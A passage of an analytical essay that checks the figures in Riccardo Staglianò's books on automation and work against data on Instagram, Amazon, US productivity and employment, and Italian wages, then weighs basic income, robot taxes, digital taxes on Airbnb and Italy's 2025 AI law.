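The corrected figure for 2012, 2.3 million users per employee, is a tenth of the book's but still astonishing. Instagram had no income that year. It did not carry advertising until late 2013, so it needed no staff to sell it. The bottom row is a better guide to how many people it takes to run a social network as a business. The ratio there is about 1/150 of the book's, but still far higher than any newspaper or telephone company has ever reached.

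In his talks, Staglianò compares Instagram's thirteen employees with an unlabeled figure, 140,000, which is almost certainly Kodak's workforce at its height. Lanier makes the same comparison in *Who Owns the Future?* (2013), where he asks what happened to those jobs.

Most of the jobs Kodak lost had gone before Instagram existed. Kodak was down to about 20,000 employees when the app launched in October 2010, after years of competition from digital cameras. Its workers made film, photographic paper and cameras, and Instagram makes none of these. Instagram's users take their pictures with phones, which are assembled by workers at companies like Foxconn, many of them in China. A fair count of the jobs in photography today would have to include some of these workers. Part of the work therefore moved to China, though that doesn't help a former Kodak worker in Rochester, New York.

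### Shops and new industries

Another slide compares 15 employees with 47 for every $10 million "generated", and cites the Institute for Local Self-Reliance, an American group that campaigns for small local businesses. The comparison must be between Amazon and ordinary shops, since the institute has published nearly identical figures for them. Amazon's accounts for 2012 confirm the lower number. The company had 88,400 employees and $61.1 billion in sales, or 14.5 employees per $10 million.

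On these figures, each $10 million in sales that moves from shops to Amazon eliminates 32 jobs. The true loss could be smaller, because Amazon's headcount leaves out couriers who work for contractors and the staff of independent sellers on its site. It could also be larger, because when one of those sellers makes a sale, Amazon records only its fees as revenue, so it handles more goods per employee than the ratio suggests.

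The ratio has also moved in the opposite direction to what Staglianò would expect. In 2024 Amazon had about 1.56 million employees and $638 billion in sales, or 24 people per $10 million. Even with its warehouse robots and a large cloud-computing business that needs few staff, the company needed a lot of people to deliver faster.

The last of these slides puts the share of workers in firms founded after 2000 at only 0.5 per cent. This can't be right, at least for the United States, where each year's new businesses hire between two and three million people, well over 1 per cent of the workforce. Staglianò names no source, but the figure matches one in *Industrial Renewal in the 21st Century* by Thor Berger and Carl Frey, the same Frey who produced the 47 per cent estimate. They found that about 0.5 per cent of American workers were in *industries* that had not existed in 2000. A new restaurant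 is a new firm in an old industry, so they did not count its workers, but Staglianò's wording would include them.

Berger and Frey's real finding does support Staglianò, because it suggests that digital technology creates few jobs in the industries it produces. But counting the staff of new firms or industries can't measure the jobs lost or gained across an economy, since a technology may create work elsewhere. Cash machines are the standard example. The sociologist Antonio Casilli used it on an Italian mailing list to answer Leghissa (2020), who had predicted the loss of hundreds of millions of jobs. As American banks went from 100,000 cash machines to 400,000, each branch needed fewer cashiers. That made branches cheaper to run, so the banks opened 43 per cent more of them, and the total number of cashiers held steady.

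Casilli's example is now somewhat dated. The number of American bank cashiers has fallen by about a third since 2010 as customers switched to banking on their phones, much as passengers at Termini now bypass both the ticket windows and the machines. Someone who judged cashier employment by the staff of one branch in 1995 would have been wrong for about fifteen years.

### The Great Decoupling

Staglianò then looks beyond single companies to the Great Decoupling. The phrase comes from Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, then both at MIT, who popularised it in a 2012 newspaper article and in *The Second Machine Age* (2014). Their chart plots American labour productivity, meaning output per hour of work, and the number of private-sector jobs. Both rise together for half a century after the Second World War, then productivity keeps climbing while employment flattens. On page 69 Staglianò attributes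 the gap to technology, which makes the remaining workers more efficient without adding to their number.

The chart alone can't establish that. If hours per worker stay the same, employment growth roughly equals output growth minus productivity growth. If output grows by 4 per cent a year and productivity by 2, employment grows by 2 per cent and the lines run parallel. If a slump then cuts output growth to 2 per cent, employment stops growing and the lines separate, although the machines are improving no faster than before.

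The United States had two recessions in the period, one in 2001 and another that began in late 2007 and was the worst since the 1930s. Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and colleagues estimated in 2016 that competition from Chinese imports had also eliminated between 2 and 2.4 million American jobs from 1999 to 2011. The large generation born after the war was starting to retire as well.

Productivity data are a problem for Staglianò's argument. If machines had been replacing people unusually fast, output per hour should have risen unusually fast. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), it grew by 1.5 per cent a year between the end of 2007 and the end of 2019, compared with a long-term rate of 2.2 per cent since 1947. Productivity grew quickly in the early 2000s, which fits his account better, but most of the gap that alarmed people in 2012 had opened during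 a recession and a weak recovery.

Employment then recovered. American employers added over 20 million jobs between early 2010 and early 2020, and their payrolls rose from 132 million people in 2000 to about 159 million in 2026. Pescarolo likewise describes employment in Europe and the United States as growing slowly over the whole quarter-century, with only temporary interruptions in 2008 and 2020. Productivity has grown faster than employment since 2000, but the claim that employment stopped growing was out of date within a few years of the book's publication.

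### The curves in 2026

The American curves have recently started to look more like Staglianò's description again. The Bureau of Labor Statistics gives these growth rates for businesses outside farming, in per cent:

| | Output | Hours worked | Output per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 2024 | 3.2 | 0.0 | 3.2 |
| 2025 | 2.7 | 0.4 | 2.3 |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3 | 0.2 | 2.1 |

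Since 2024, American businesses have increased their output by 2.3 to 3.2 per cent a year with almost no extra work. Job growth was also weak in 2025, when employers added just 181,000 jobs, after a revision that removed some 400,000, according to the official text in The Big Game Hunter's *Employment Situation Summary* (2026). Growth then picked up a little. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported the gain in *Payroll employment increased by 885,000 from October 2025 to October 2026*. PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reported that later revisions took 78,000 off the autumn figures.

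AI may be part of the reason. Bonfiglioli (2025), in *L'intelligenza artificiale e il lavoro*, reports that AI adoption slowed employment growth in the United States. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) instead points to high interest rates and inflation. The economist Dean Baker, in Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026), points to net immigration of close to zero. When hardly anyone new is looking for work, an economy can add only 47,000 jobs a month, as the United States did that autumn, without unemployment rising. A shortage of workers can slow employment growth just as a shortage of jobs can, but it should lower the unemployment rate rather than raise it. In November 2026 the rate fell to 4 per cent.

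Italy is a harder case for *Al posto tuo*, which tells Italians that the foreign reports are about them. Employment there has boomed while productivity has failed to improve, the reverse of what the book describes. Istat, the national statistics office, counted about 24.2 million people in work in October 2025, well over a million more than when Staglianò was writing. In December 2025 the economist Lorenzo Bini Smaghi, in an article collected in Il Foglio's *Mercato del lavoro*, called for deep reforms of work, education and welfare to raise productivity. lavoce.info's *Un falso enigma sul lavoro* (2024) rejects the idea that the economy had become less productive since the pandemic, but allows that productivity growth may have been close to zero. It also points out that Italy had the lowest employment rate in Europe.

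Italian productivity has been stagnant for three decades. *Lavoro e salari in Italia*, a volume by Italian economists, lists this as one cause of the country's low wages, alongside deregulated contracts and the lack of an industrial policy. If web companies and robots were replacing Italian workers on a large scale, each remaining worker would be producing more. This evidence suggests that Italy has suffered from too little new technology at work, or from using it badly.

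### "But America is at full employment"

The full-employment objection that Staglianò heard from his audiences still holds up. American unemployment was about 4.1 per cent when *Lavoretti* went to press in late 2017, and it is almost the same nine years later, after a pandemic and the arrival of large language models.

One possible reply is that the unemployment rate leaves people out. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) reports that 7 million Americans were unemployed in August 2026. Another 5.7 million wanted a job but did not count as unemployed, mostly because they had not looked recently, and 4.4 million worked part time because they couldn't get full-time hours. The three groups together make up just under 10 per cent of everyone who works or wants to.

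That is a lot of people, but every economy has some in each group. If technology were causing unemployment, the groups should be growing. The broadest measure, the share of Americans aged 16 and over with a job, fell from a peak of 64.7 per cent in 2000 to 59.3 per cent in November 2026, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026). Most of that fall seems to be due to ageing, since the measure includes pensioners. The Dangerous Economist (2026), a blog, recommends looking only at people aged 25 to 54, few of whom have retired. Their employment rate was 80.7 per cent in 2023, about one point below its peak in 2000.

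*Lavoretti* suggests a better reply, that people have work but it has got worse. Codeluppi (2018), in *Lavoretti. Perché la share economy ci rende più poveri*, summarises the book's thesis as the spread of flexible, underpaid jobs that force people to take on more of them to get by. Making this reply means giving up the claim that jobs are disappearing, at least for now.

At the time there was striking evidence that work was getting worse. Watching America's *In the United States, Only Insecure or Non-Traditional Employment Is Growing* (2016) reported a finding by the economists Larry Katz and Alan Krueger that precarious and non-traditional work accounted for all the growth in American jobs between 2005 and 2015. But in 2019 Katz and Krueger revisited their survey and concluded that such work had grown only modestly. The Italian evidence for the years before the book has held up better.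 Tronti, in *Crescita occupazionale, lavoro discontinuo e semioccupazione*, shows that the share of workers who worked 41 hours a week or more fell from 24.5 to 18.2 per cent between 2007 and 2016, while short and temporary contracts multiplied. Part-time work later fell from 18.8 per cent in 2019 to 16.7 in 2024, according to Pescarolo's figures.

The middle class can also shrink while total employment grows. Osservatorio sui Conti Pubblici Italiani's *I robot ci rubano il lavoro?*, a rebuttal of fears about robots, makes this distinction, citing research on 16 European countries where the share of middle-paid jobs fell between 1993 and 2010 while the shares of low-paid and high-paid jobs rose. This finding supports Staglianò's claim about middle-class work better than the Great Decoupling does. The rebuttal also says that Italy lost about 200,000 jobs to automation and gained as many, but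 these figures were forecasts from the World Economic Forum's 2016 report.

The full-employment objection is weakest on pay. Il diario del lavoro's *E finalmente anche gli economisti scoprono il problema salari* observed that no recovery in fifty years that had lasted so long and cut unemployment so sharply had done so little for wages in Europe and America. By the third quarter of 2026, American workers' share of what businesses produce had fallen to 53 per cent, the lowest since the Bureau of Labor Statistics series began in 1947. Hourly pay still rose 1 per cent over the year after inflation, but output per hour rose 2.1 per cent.

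Winner-takes-all markets may explain part of this. In *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (2020), David Autor and colleagues found that American sales had become concentrated in a few very productive companies that spend relatively little of their revenue on wages. When customers move to such a company, labour's share of the economy falls, even if no employer cuts anyone's pay. Instagram in 2012 was an extreme case of such a company, and the example is more useful for showing this effect than for counting Kodak's lost jobs. The paper's data end in 2012, though, so they can't show whether the same shift produced the record low of 2026.

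## Basic income, robot taxes and the debate in Italy

In his prologue, Staglianò writes that nobody can stop the technology or should want to. He would rather switch off the autopilot and take back the driver's seat. He thinks politicians and trade unionists everywhere should be working on the problem without pause, but he doesn't say there what they should do. The back-cover text in IRPET's *Presentazione del volume Al posto tuo* (2016) calls for "radical countermeasures", but neither it nor the Festival della Mente summary of his talk names any. Staglianò's slides conclude with "serve la politica" (roughly, "this is a job for politics").

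The slides then quote Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warning that automation would cause unemployment that made the Depression look like a joke. Wiener published this in 1950, shortly before two decades of very low unemployment in the West, so it is an odd quotation to support the argument that this time is different.

In June 2016, IRPET, Tuscany's economic research institute, presented Staglianò's book at the regional government's offices in Florence, two days after 77 per cent of Swiss voters rejected a basic income. Andrea Bonaccorsi, a professor of engineering management at Pisa, was the discussant, and Enrico Rossi, the region's president, gave the closing speech.

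### Basic income

A basic income is a regular payment to everyone, whether or not they work. Supporters who cite automation argue that if machines take most jobs, wages will no longer give most people a share of what the economy produces, so the state must distribute it directly. In *Lavoretti*, Staglianò reports Elon Musk's fear that governments will have to pay a basic income to prevent civil war. He cites Musk to show that the alarm has spread to people nobody could call Luddites, without necessarily endorsing the policy.

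Staglianò had been rather sarcastic about basic income in *Al posto tuo*, in a passage that the journalist and philosopher Roberto Ciccarelli quotes in *Anche i robot vogliono il reddito di base* (Ciccarelli, 2016). Silicon Valley likes the idea, he writes, provided somebody else pays, and its libertarians would ideally abolish all federal aid and distribute the money as cheques.

A basic income of €500 a month for Italy's adults, who number about 50 million, would cost €300 billion a year, more than an eighth of the country's output. Taxes would recover some of this from people who don't need it, but tax rates would have to rise a lot. The libertarian version avoids the rise by cancelling other benefits, so a disabled person who now receives more than €500 a month would be worse off.

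Ciccarelli wants a basic income funded from the financial bubble around the new economy. He distinguishes jobs, which may disappear, from work, which won't, because people will still write the software and do the service jobs that automation creates. He expects those jobs to be few, badly paid and unprotected, so people would need the money even at full employment. This makes his argument stronger than Musk's, since it doesn't require robots to end work. He is also wary of the book's forecast that self-driving lorries will put 3.5 million people out of work. That is roughly the number of all American truck drivers, so the figure is an upper limit.

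Critics of a universal subsidy say it would discourage people from looking for work, according to *L'anestesia di cittadinanza*, published in Bollettino ADAPT, a labour research association's bulletin. Some evidence supports this, though the effect seems small. In *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024), Eva Vivalt and colleagues studied an American trial that gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years. The recipients worked a little over an hour a week less than a comparison group. However, a three-year trial can't show what people would do if the payments lasted for life.

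Bollettino ADAPT's *Volete davvero una Repubblica fondata sul sussidio e non sul lavoro* makes a more basic objection. Its title, "Do you really want a republic founded on subsidy and not on work", plays on the first article of the Italian constitution, which founds the republic on work. The article calls much of the basic income debate fatalistic and argues that politics should aim at decent jobs. Staglianò is closer to this view than one might expect. In *Lavoretti* he makes a similar joke about a country founded on the odd job, and in *Al posto tuo* he writes that work is above all a source of identity, which a basic income does not replace.

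The book also describes a campaign called Wages for Facebook, which holds that users' posts and likes are unpaid labour. Paying users for them wouldn't replace a salary. Facebook's entire 2015 profit of $3.7 billion, shared among its 1.59 billion users, would have given each of them $2.32 for the year.

### The "reddito di cittadinanza" and what replaced it

Ciccarelli predicted that no government would accept a basic income, and that Italy would remain the only European country without a minimum income. Blitz Quotidiano's *Reddito minimo* reported in 2016 that the government was already planning to pay about €320 a month to a million poor people. Ciccarelli was right about basic income, but Italy did introduce a national minimum income for poor households in January 2018. In 2019, a coalition of the Five Star Movement and the League replaced it with the much larger *reddito di cittadinanza*,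 or "citizenship income".

The name and some of the movement's rhetoric suggested a basic income. *Perché non è vero che chi ha un reddito non fa più*, on Il Blog di Beppe Grillo, compares future robots to the slaves who gave Athenian citizens their leisure, and proposes separating income from jobs. But the movement's bill was selective and assessed whole households, as Romano and Zitelli (2018) explain in *Il reddito di base è una cosa seria*. The final law also required adults who could work to accept suitable job offers. That condition makes sense only if there are jobs to offer, so the law rested on nearly the opposite of Staglianò's premise.

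Giorgia Meloni's government abolished the scheme at the end of 2023 and split its recipients into two groups. The table compares the hypothetical basic income above with the Italian schemes, using the amounts in force when each scheme began.

| | Who qualifies | Monthly maximum for one person | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic income (hypothetical) | Every adult | €500 | None |
| Reddito di cittadinanza, 2019–2023 | Poor households | €780, including rent | Accept suitable work if able |
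| Assegno di inclusione, from January 2024 | Poor households with a child, a disabled person, someone over 60 or someone in a social-care programme | €780, including rent, for most | Accept suitable work if able |
| Supporto per la formazione e il lavoro, from September 2023 | Other poor adults aged 18 to 59 | €350, for up to a year | Attend training or similar activities |

The government later raised the training allowance to €500. Even so, the people who lost most from the change are the ones who matter most to Staglianò's argument. A 45-year-old ticket clerk who lives alone and loses her job can claim unemployment insurance for up to two years. After that, she gets a training allowance if she is poor enough, but it helps only if there is a job to train for.

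In *Hanno vinto i ricchi* (2024), Staglianò writes that neither the reddito di cittadinanza nor a minimum wage would have fixed the structural causes of Italy's weakness, but that both would certainly have helped. The evidence on poverty supports him. Istat estimated that income support in 2020, mainly the reddito di cittadinanza and an emergency pandemic payment, kept a million people out of absolute poverty. The minimum wage was never tested. The opposition proposed €9 an hour in 2023, but Meloni's majority blocked it, arguing that collective agreements already covered most workers and that a legal minimum could lower their pay.

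### Taxing robots

A robot tax is a tax on firms that replace workers with machines. Bill Gates explained his proposal for one to the news site Quartz in February 2017, and Staglianò mentions it in *Lavoretti*. A factory worker who produces $50,000 worth of work pays income tax, and Gates thought a robot that did the same job should bring in a similar amount of tax. Governments could spend the money on teaching and care for the elderly. He also welcomed the possibility that the tax would slow automation.

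At Termini, a robot tax would probably raise money without saving any clerks' jobs. On the earlier assumptions, a clerk costs €60,000 a year and sells 44,000 tickets, while a machine costs €6,000 and sells 182,500, the same number as 4.1 clerks. Taxes and contributions make up about 45 per cent of the cost of employing an average Italian, or €27,000 here. If the railway had to pay that amount for every 44,000 tickets sold by machine, each machine would owe about €112,000 a year. Selling a ticket by machine would then cost 65 cents instead of 3, compared with €1.36 for a clerk. A tax that only replaces the lost revenue leaves the machine cheaper whenever it costs less than the take-home pay of the clerks it replaces.

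Deciding what to tax is harder. An inspector can count ticket machines, but passengers in Lazio have been switching to an app on their own phones. Lawrence Summers, a former US treasury secretary, replied to Gates by asking why anyone would tax robots but not boarding-pass kiosks, word processors or mobile banking. He also objected that the tax would discourage investment that makes a country richer. That objection has some force in Italy, where stagnant productivity suggests that firms need more machines.

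The Italian news agency AGI (2017) reported that the economist Joseph Stiglitz suggested taxing the companies that sell AI and have the most market power, such as Google and Apple. This would avoid the problem of counting robots, since nobody would have to define one, but the tax office would have to find the companies' profits.

### €69,168 in France

One of Staglianò's slides illustrates that difficulty with a tax bill of €69,168, paid in France for 2015. The figure has no company name beside it, but it is almost certainly that of Airbnb, the accommodation platform, which appears earlier in the slides. French newspapers reported that Airbnb paid €92,944 there for 2016, close enough to make the 2015 figure credible.

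The slide lists the tax alongside €481 million, presumably what guests paid for their stays, and a 12 per cent commission of €65 million. These figures are slightly inconsistent, since 12 per cent of €481 million is about €58 million, and €65 million would be 13.5 per cent. Airbnb charged hosts 3 per cent and guests 6 to 12 per cent at the time, so either rate is possible. At either rate, the tax was about 0.1 per cent of Airbnb's commission.

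Airbnb did this legally. Its Irish company took the commissions, while its French company provided marketing and declared a small profit. At the French rate of one third, €69,168 in tax corresponds to a profit of about €207,000. The slide compares the tax with revenue, but corporation tax applies to profit. Airbnb was reportedly losing money worldwide in 2015, so France might have collected very little even if the company had booked every French commission in Paris.

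France and Italy have since introduced a 3 per cent tax on large companies' revenue from digital services, France in 2019 and Italy in 2020. On commissions of €65 million, the tax would be €1.95 million, 28 times the amount on the slide. The main objection is that customers end up paying the tax, and Google added a surcharge to advertisements shown in Italy. The United States also regards these taxes as an attack on its companies and has threatened tariffs.

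Italy got far more from Airbnb by pursuing its hosts' income tax. A 2017 law required platforms to withhold 21 per cent of the rent on short lets and pass it to the state. Airbnb fought the law up to the European Court of Justice and largely lost, and in December 2023 it agreed to pay €576 million for the years 2017 to 2021.

### Whether robots are to blame

Several Italians who used the book accepted its examples but not its explanation. In a booklet by Roberto Centazzo, De Martin and colleagues, Noi Restiamo ("We're staying"), a left-wing campaign of young people who refuse to emigrate for work, cited the book as a journalistic survey of jobs at risk. The introduction asks who will buy the goods if machines leave fewer people with wages. It also warns against blaming technology alone for inequality, and points to the political turn against labour that began in the late 1970s. Centazzo,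 a specialist in innovation at small firms, concludes that changing how things are produced also requires changing how the proceeds are shared.

Giorgio Gosetti, in *Guardare “dentro” il lavoro*, calls technology an "organisational variable". He rejects both the idea that it automatically frees people from dull work and the idea that it can only serve capital. The same system can give one worker more autonomy and another a faster pace, depending on who designs the job. So he wants researchers to study the number of jobs and also their quality, including pay, physical strain, complexity and the worker's say in decisions. He worries particularly about unpaid work, such as answering messages outside contracted hours.

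His question is still relevant. In May 2026 Fondazione Di Vittorio (2026), the research foundation of the Cgil union, published a study of AI in factories which reports that work has intensified, under a heading that compares workers to robots. Passerini and Seghezzi (2026), in *IA, lavoro e trasformazione sociale*, also conclude that AI's effects depend on how firms organise work and on bargaining and training. They report that 46,000 Italian job adverts mentioned AI skills in 2025, about 1.4 per cent of the total, and that demand for entry-level roles seems to be growing. Adverts are a weak guide to hiring, but these show no sign of the problem facing young workers in the United States.

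Antonio Casilli, the sociologist who used the example of cash machines, disagrees with Staglianò more directly. In *Digital labour, automatizzazione e ruolo dei sindacati* (Casilli, 2017), he told an Italian mailing list about his interview with Corriere della Sera, whose headline said it wasn't true that robots would steal our jobs. The headline contradicts the book's subtitle almost word for word, though Casilli may not have had Staglianò in mind. In *Schiavi del clic* (2020), he argues that automation hides human labour instead of ending it. Behind systems that seem to run by themselves, people label images, check transcripts and remove violent posts, often at home or in poor countries, for a few cents per task.

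Watson fits this description, since oncologists had to colour-code its treatments by hand. But Casilli's point doesn't refute Staglianò's. If an Italian translator loses €2,000 a month and someone in Madagascar earns €100 correcting the software's output, the translator is still out of a job even though some human work has survived. Showing that nothing has been lost overall would require comparing hours and pay on both sides, but the hidden workers are hard to count.

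### From robots to odd jobs

Staglianò moved closer to Casilli's view in his next book, *Lavoretti*, which is about the gig economy, paid work done job by job through digital platforms, usually without an employment contract. These workers have work, but on bad terms, because the platform's owner takes a commission on every job while they carry the risk. Staglianò contrasts Travis Kalanick, the co-founder of Uber, who built a fortune of seven billion from nothing in five years, with Uber drivers who slept in car parks near San Francisco airport to get the best fares.

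He argues that this also endangers the welfare state. Platforms avoid tax, and in a passage that Gosetti quotes (p. 14), Staglianò adds that they pay no pension contributions for their workers. As a result, workers on low pay now will be poor in old age.

*Lavoretti* is more specific about remedies than the earlier prologue. Staglianò reports that unions abroad had paid for lawsuits, courts had ruled for the workers, and some employers had made contractors employees without waiting for a court order. He complains that Italy was hardly paying attention, but that soon changed. Couriers for the delivery company Foodora had gone on strike in Turin in 2016, and in January 2020 Italy's highest court ruled that they were entitled to employees' protections. Just Eat began hiring its Italian couriers as employees in 2021. European Union countries then had until 2 December 2026 to apply a directive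 that presumes an employment contract where a platform directs and controls the work.

Platforms object that employing couriers makes deliveries more expensive and takes away the flexibility some of them want. Both objections are probably true to some extent. But courts can apply this remedy without knowing how many jobs AI will destroy, which is a considerable advantage over a basic income or a robot tax.

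### From machines to millionaires

Staglianò has devoted his latest books to wages and wealth, although generative AI would seem to be the ideal subject for a sequel to *Al posto tuo*. *Hanno vinto i ricchi* starts from an OECD chart of average wages in 22 European countries between 1990 and 2020. Wages rose by 33 per cent in Germany and 31 per cent in France, and fell only in Italy, by 2.9 per cent. Robots are a poor explanation for Italy's decline, since Germany has about twice as many per factory worker.

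In *Tassare i milionari*, Staglianò (2026) now blames a forty-year war by capital against workers. He cites a calculation from the business newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore that labour's share of value added fell by 12 points between 2020 and 2023. Starting in 2020 exaggerates the fall, because lockdowns had sharply reduced profits, but his general complaint about Italian pay doesn't depend on this figure. He proposes taxing millionaires, and the Festival dell'Economia's *Tax the millionaires* (2026) advertised his talk in Trento with the words "Take the rich to give to the poor".

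The economist Nannicini replies that the rich can easily move their portfolios, and would rather raise inheritance tax and update the property register. He notes that revenue from France's wealth tax fell from €5 billion to little more than €1 billion, but most of the drop came when France limited the tax to property in 2018, which weakens the example. Liberati and Paradiso (2026), in *Tassare i ricchi*, see the slogan as an admission that ordinary income tax no longer reaches great wealth, since governments struggle to establish what people own and where, a difficulty they also have with companies such as Airbnb.

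### The 2025 AI law

Italy's most direct response to AI at work is Law 132 of September 2025. Employers must tell workers when they use AI, and may not use it in ways that discriminate against them or violate their dignity. The law also creates an observatory at the labour ministry to monitor AI's effects on employment and identify the most exposed sectors. It contains no robot tax and no income for people displaced by AI. Trenitalia could use software for all its customer assistance and still comply, provided it informed the staff and respected their existing rights.

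Professionals get stronger protection. Lawyers, accountants and others in the intellectual professions may use AI only to support their work, which must remain mainly human, and they must tell clients about it. In healthcare, AI may assist with diagnosis and treatment, but a doctor must always make the decision, so Italy could not copy the later stages of Utah's acne pilot, in which patients get a prescription before a doctor has seen it.
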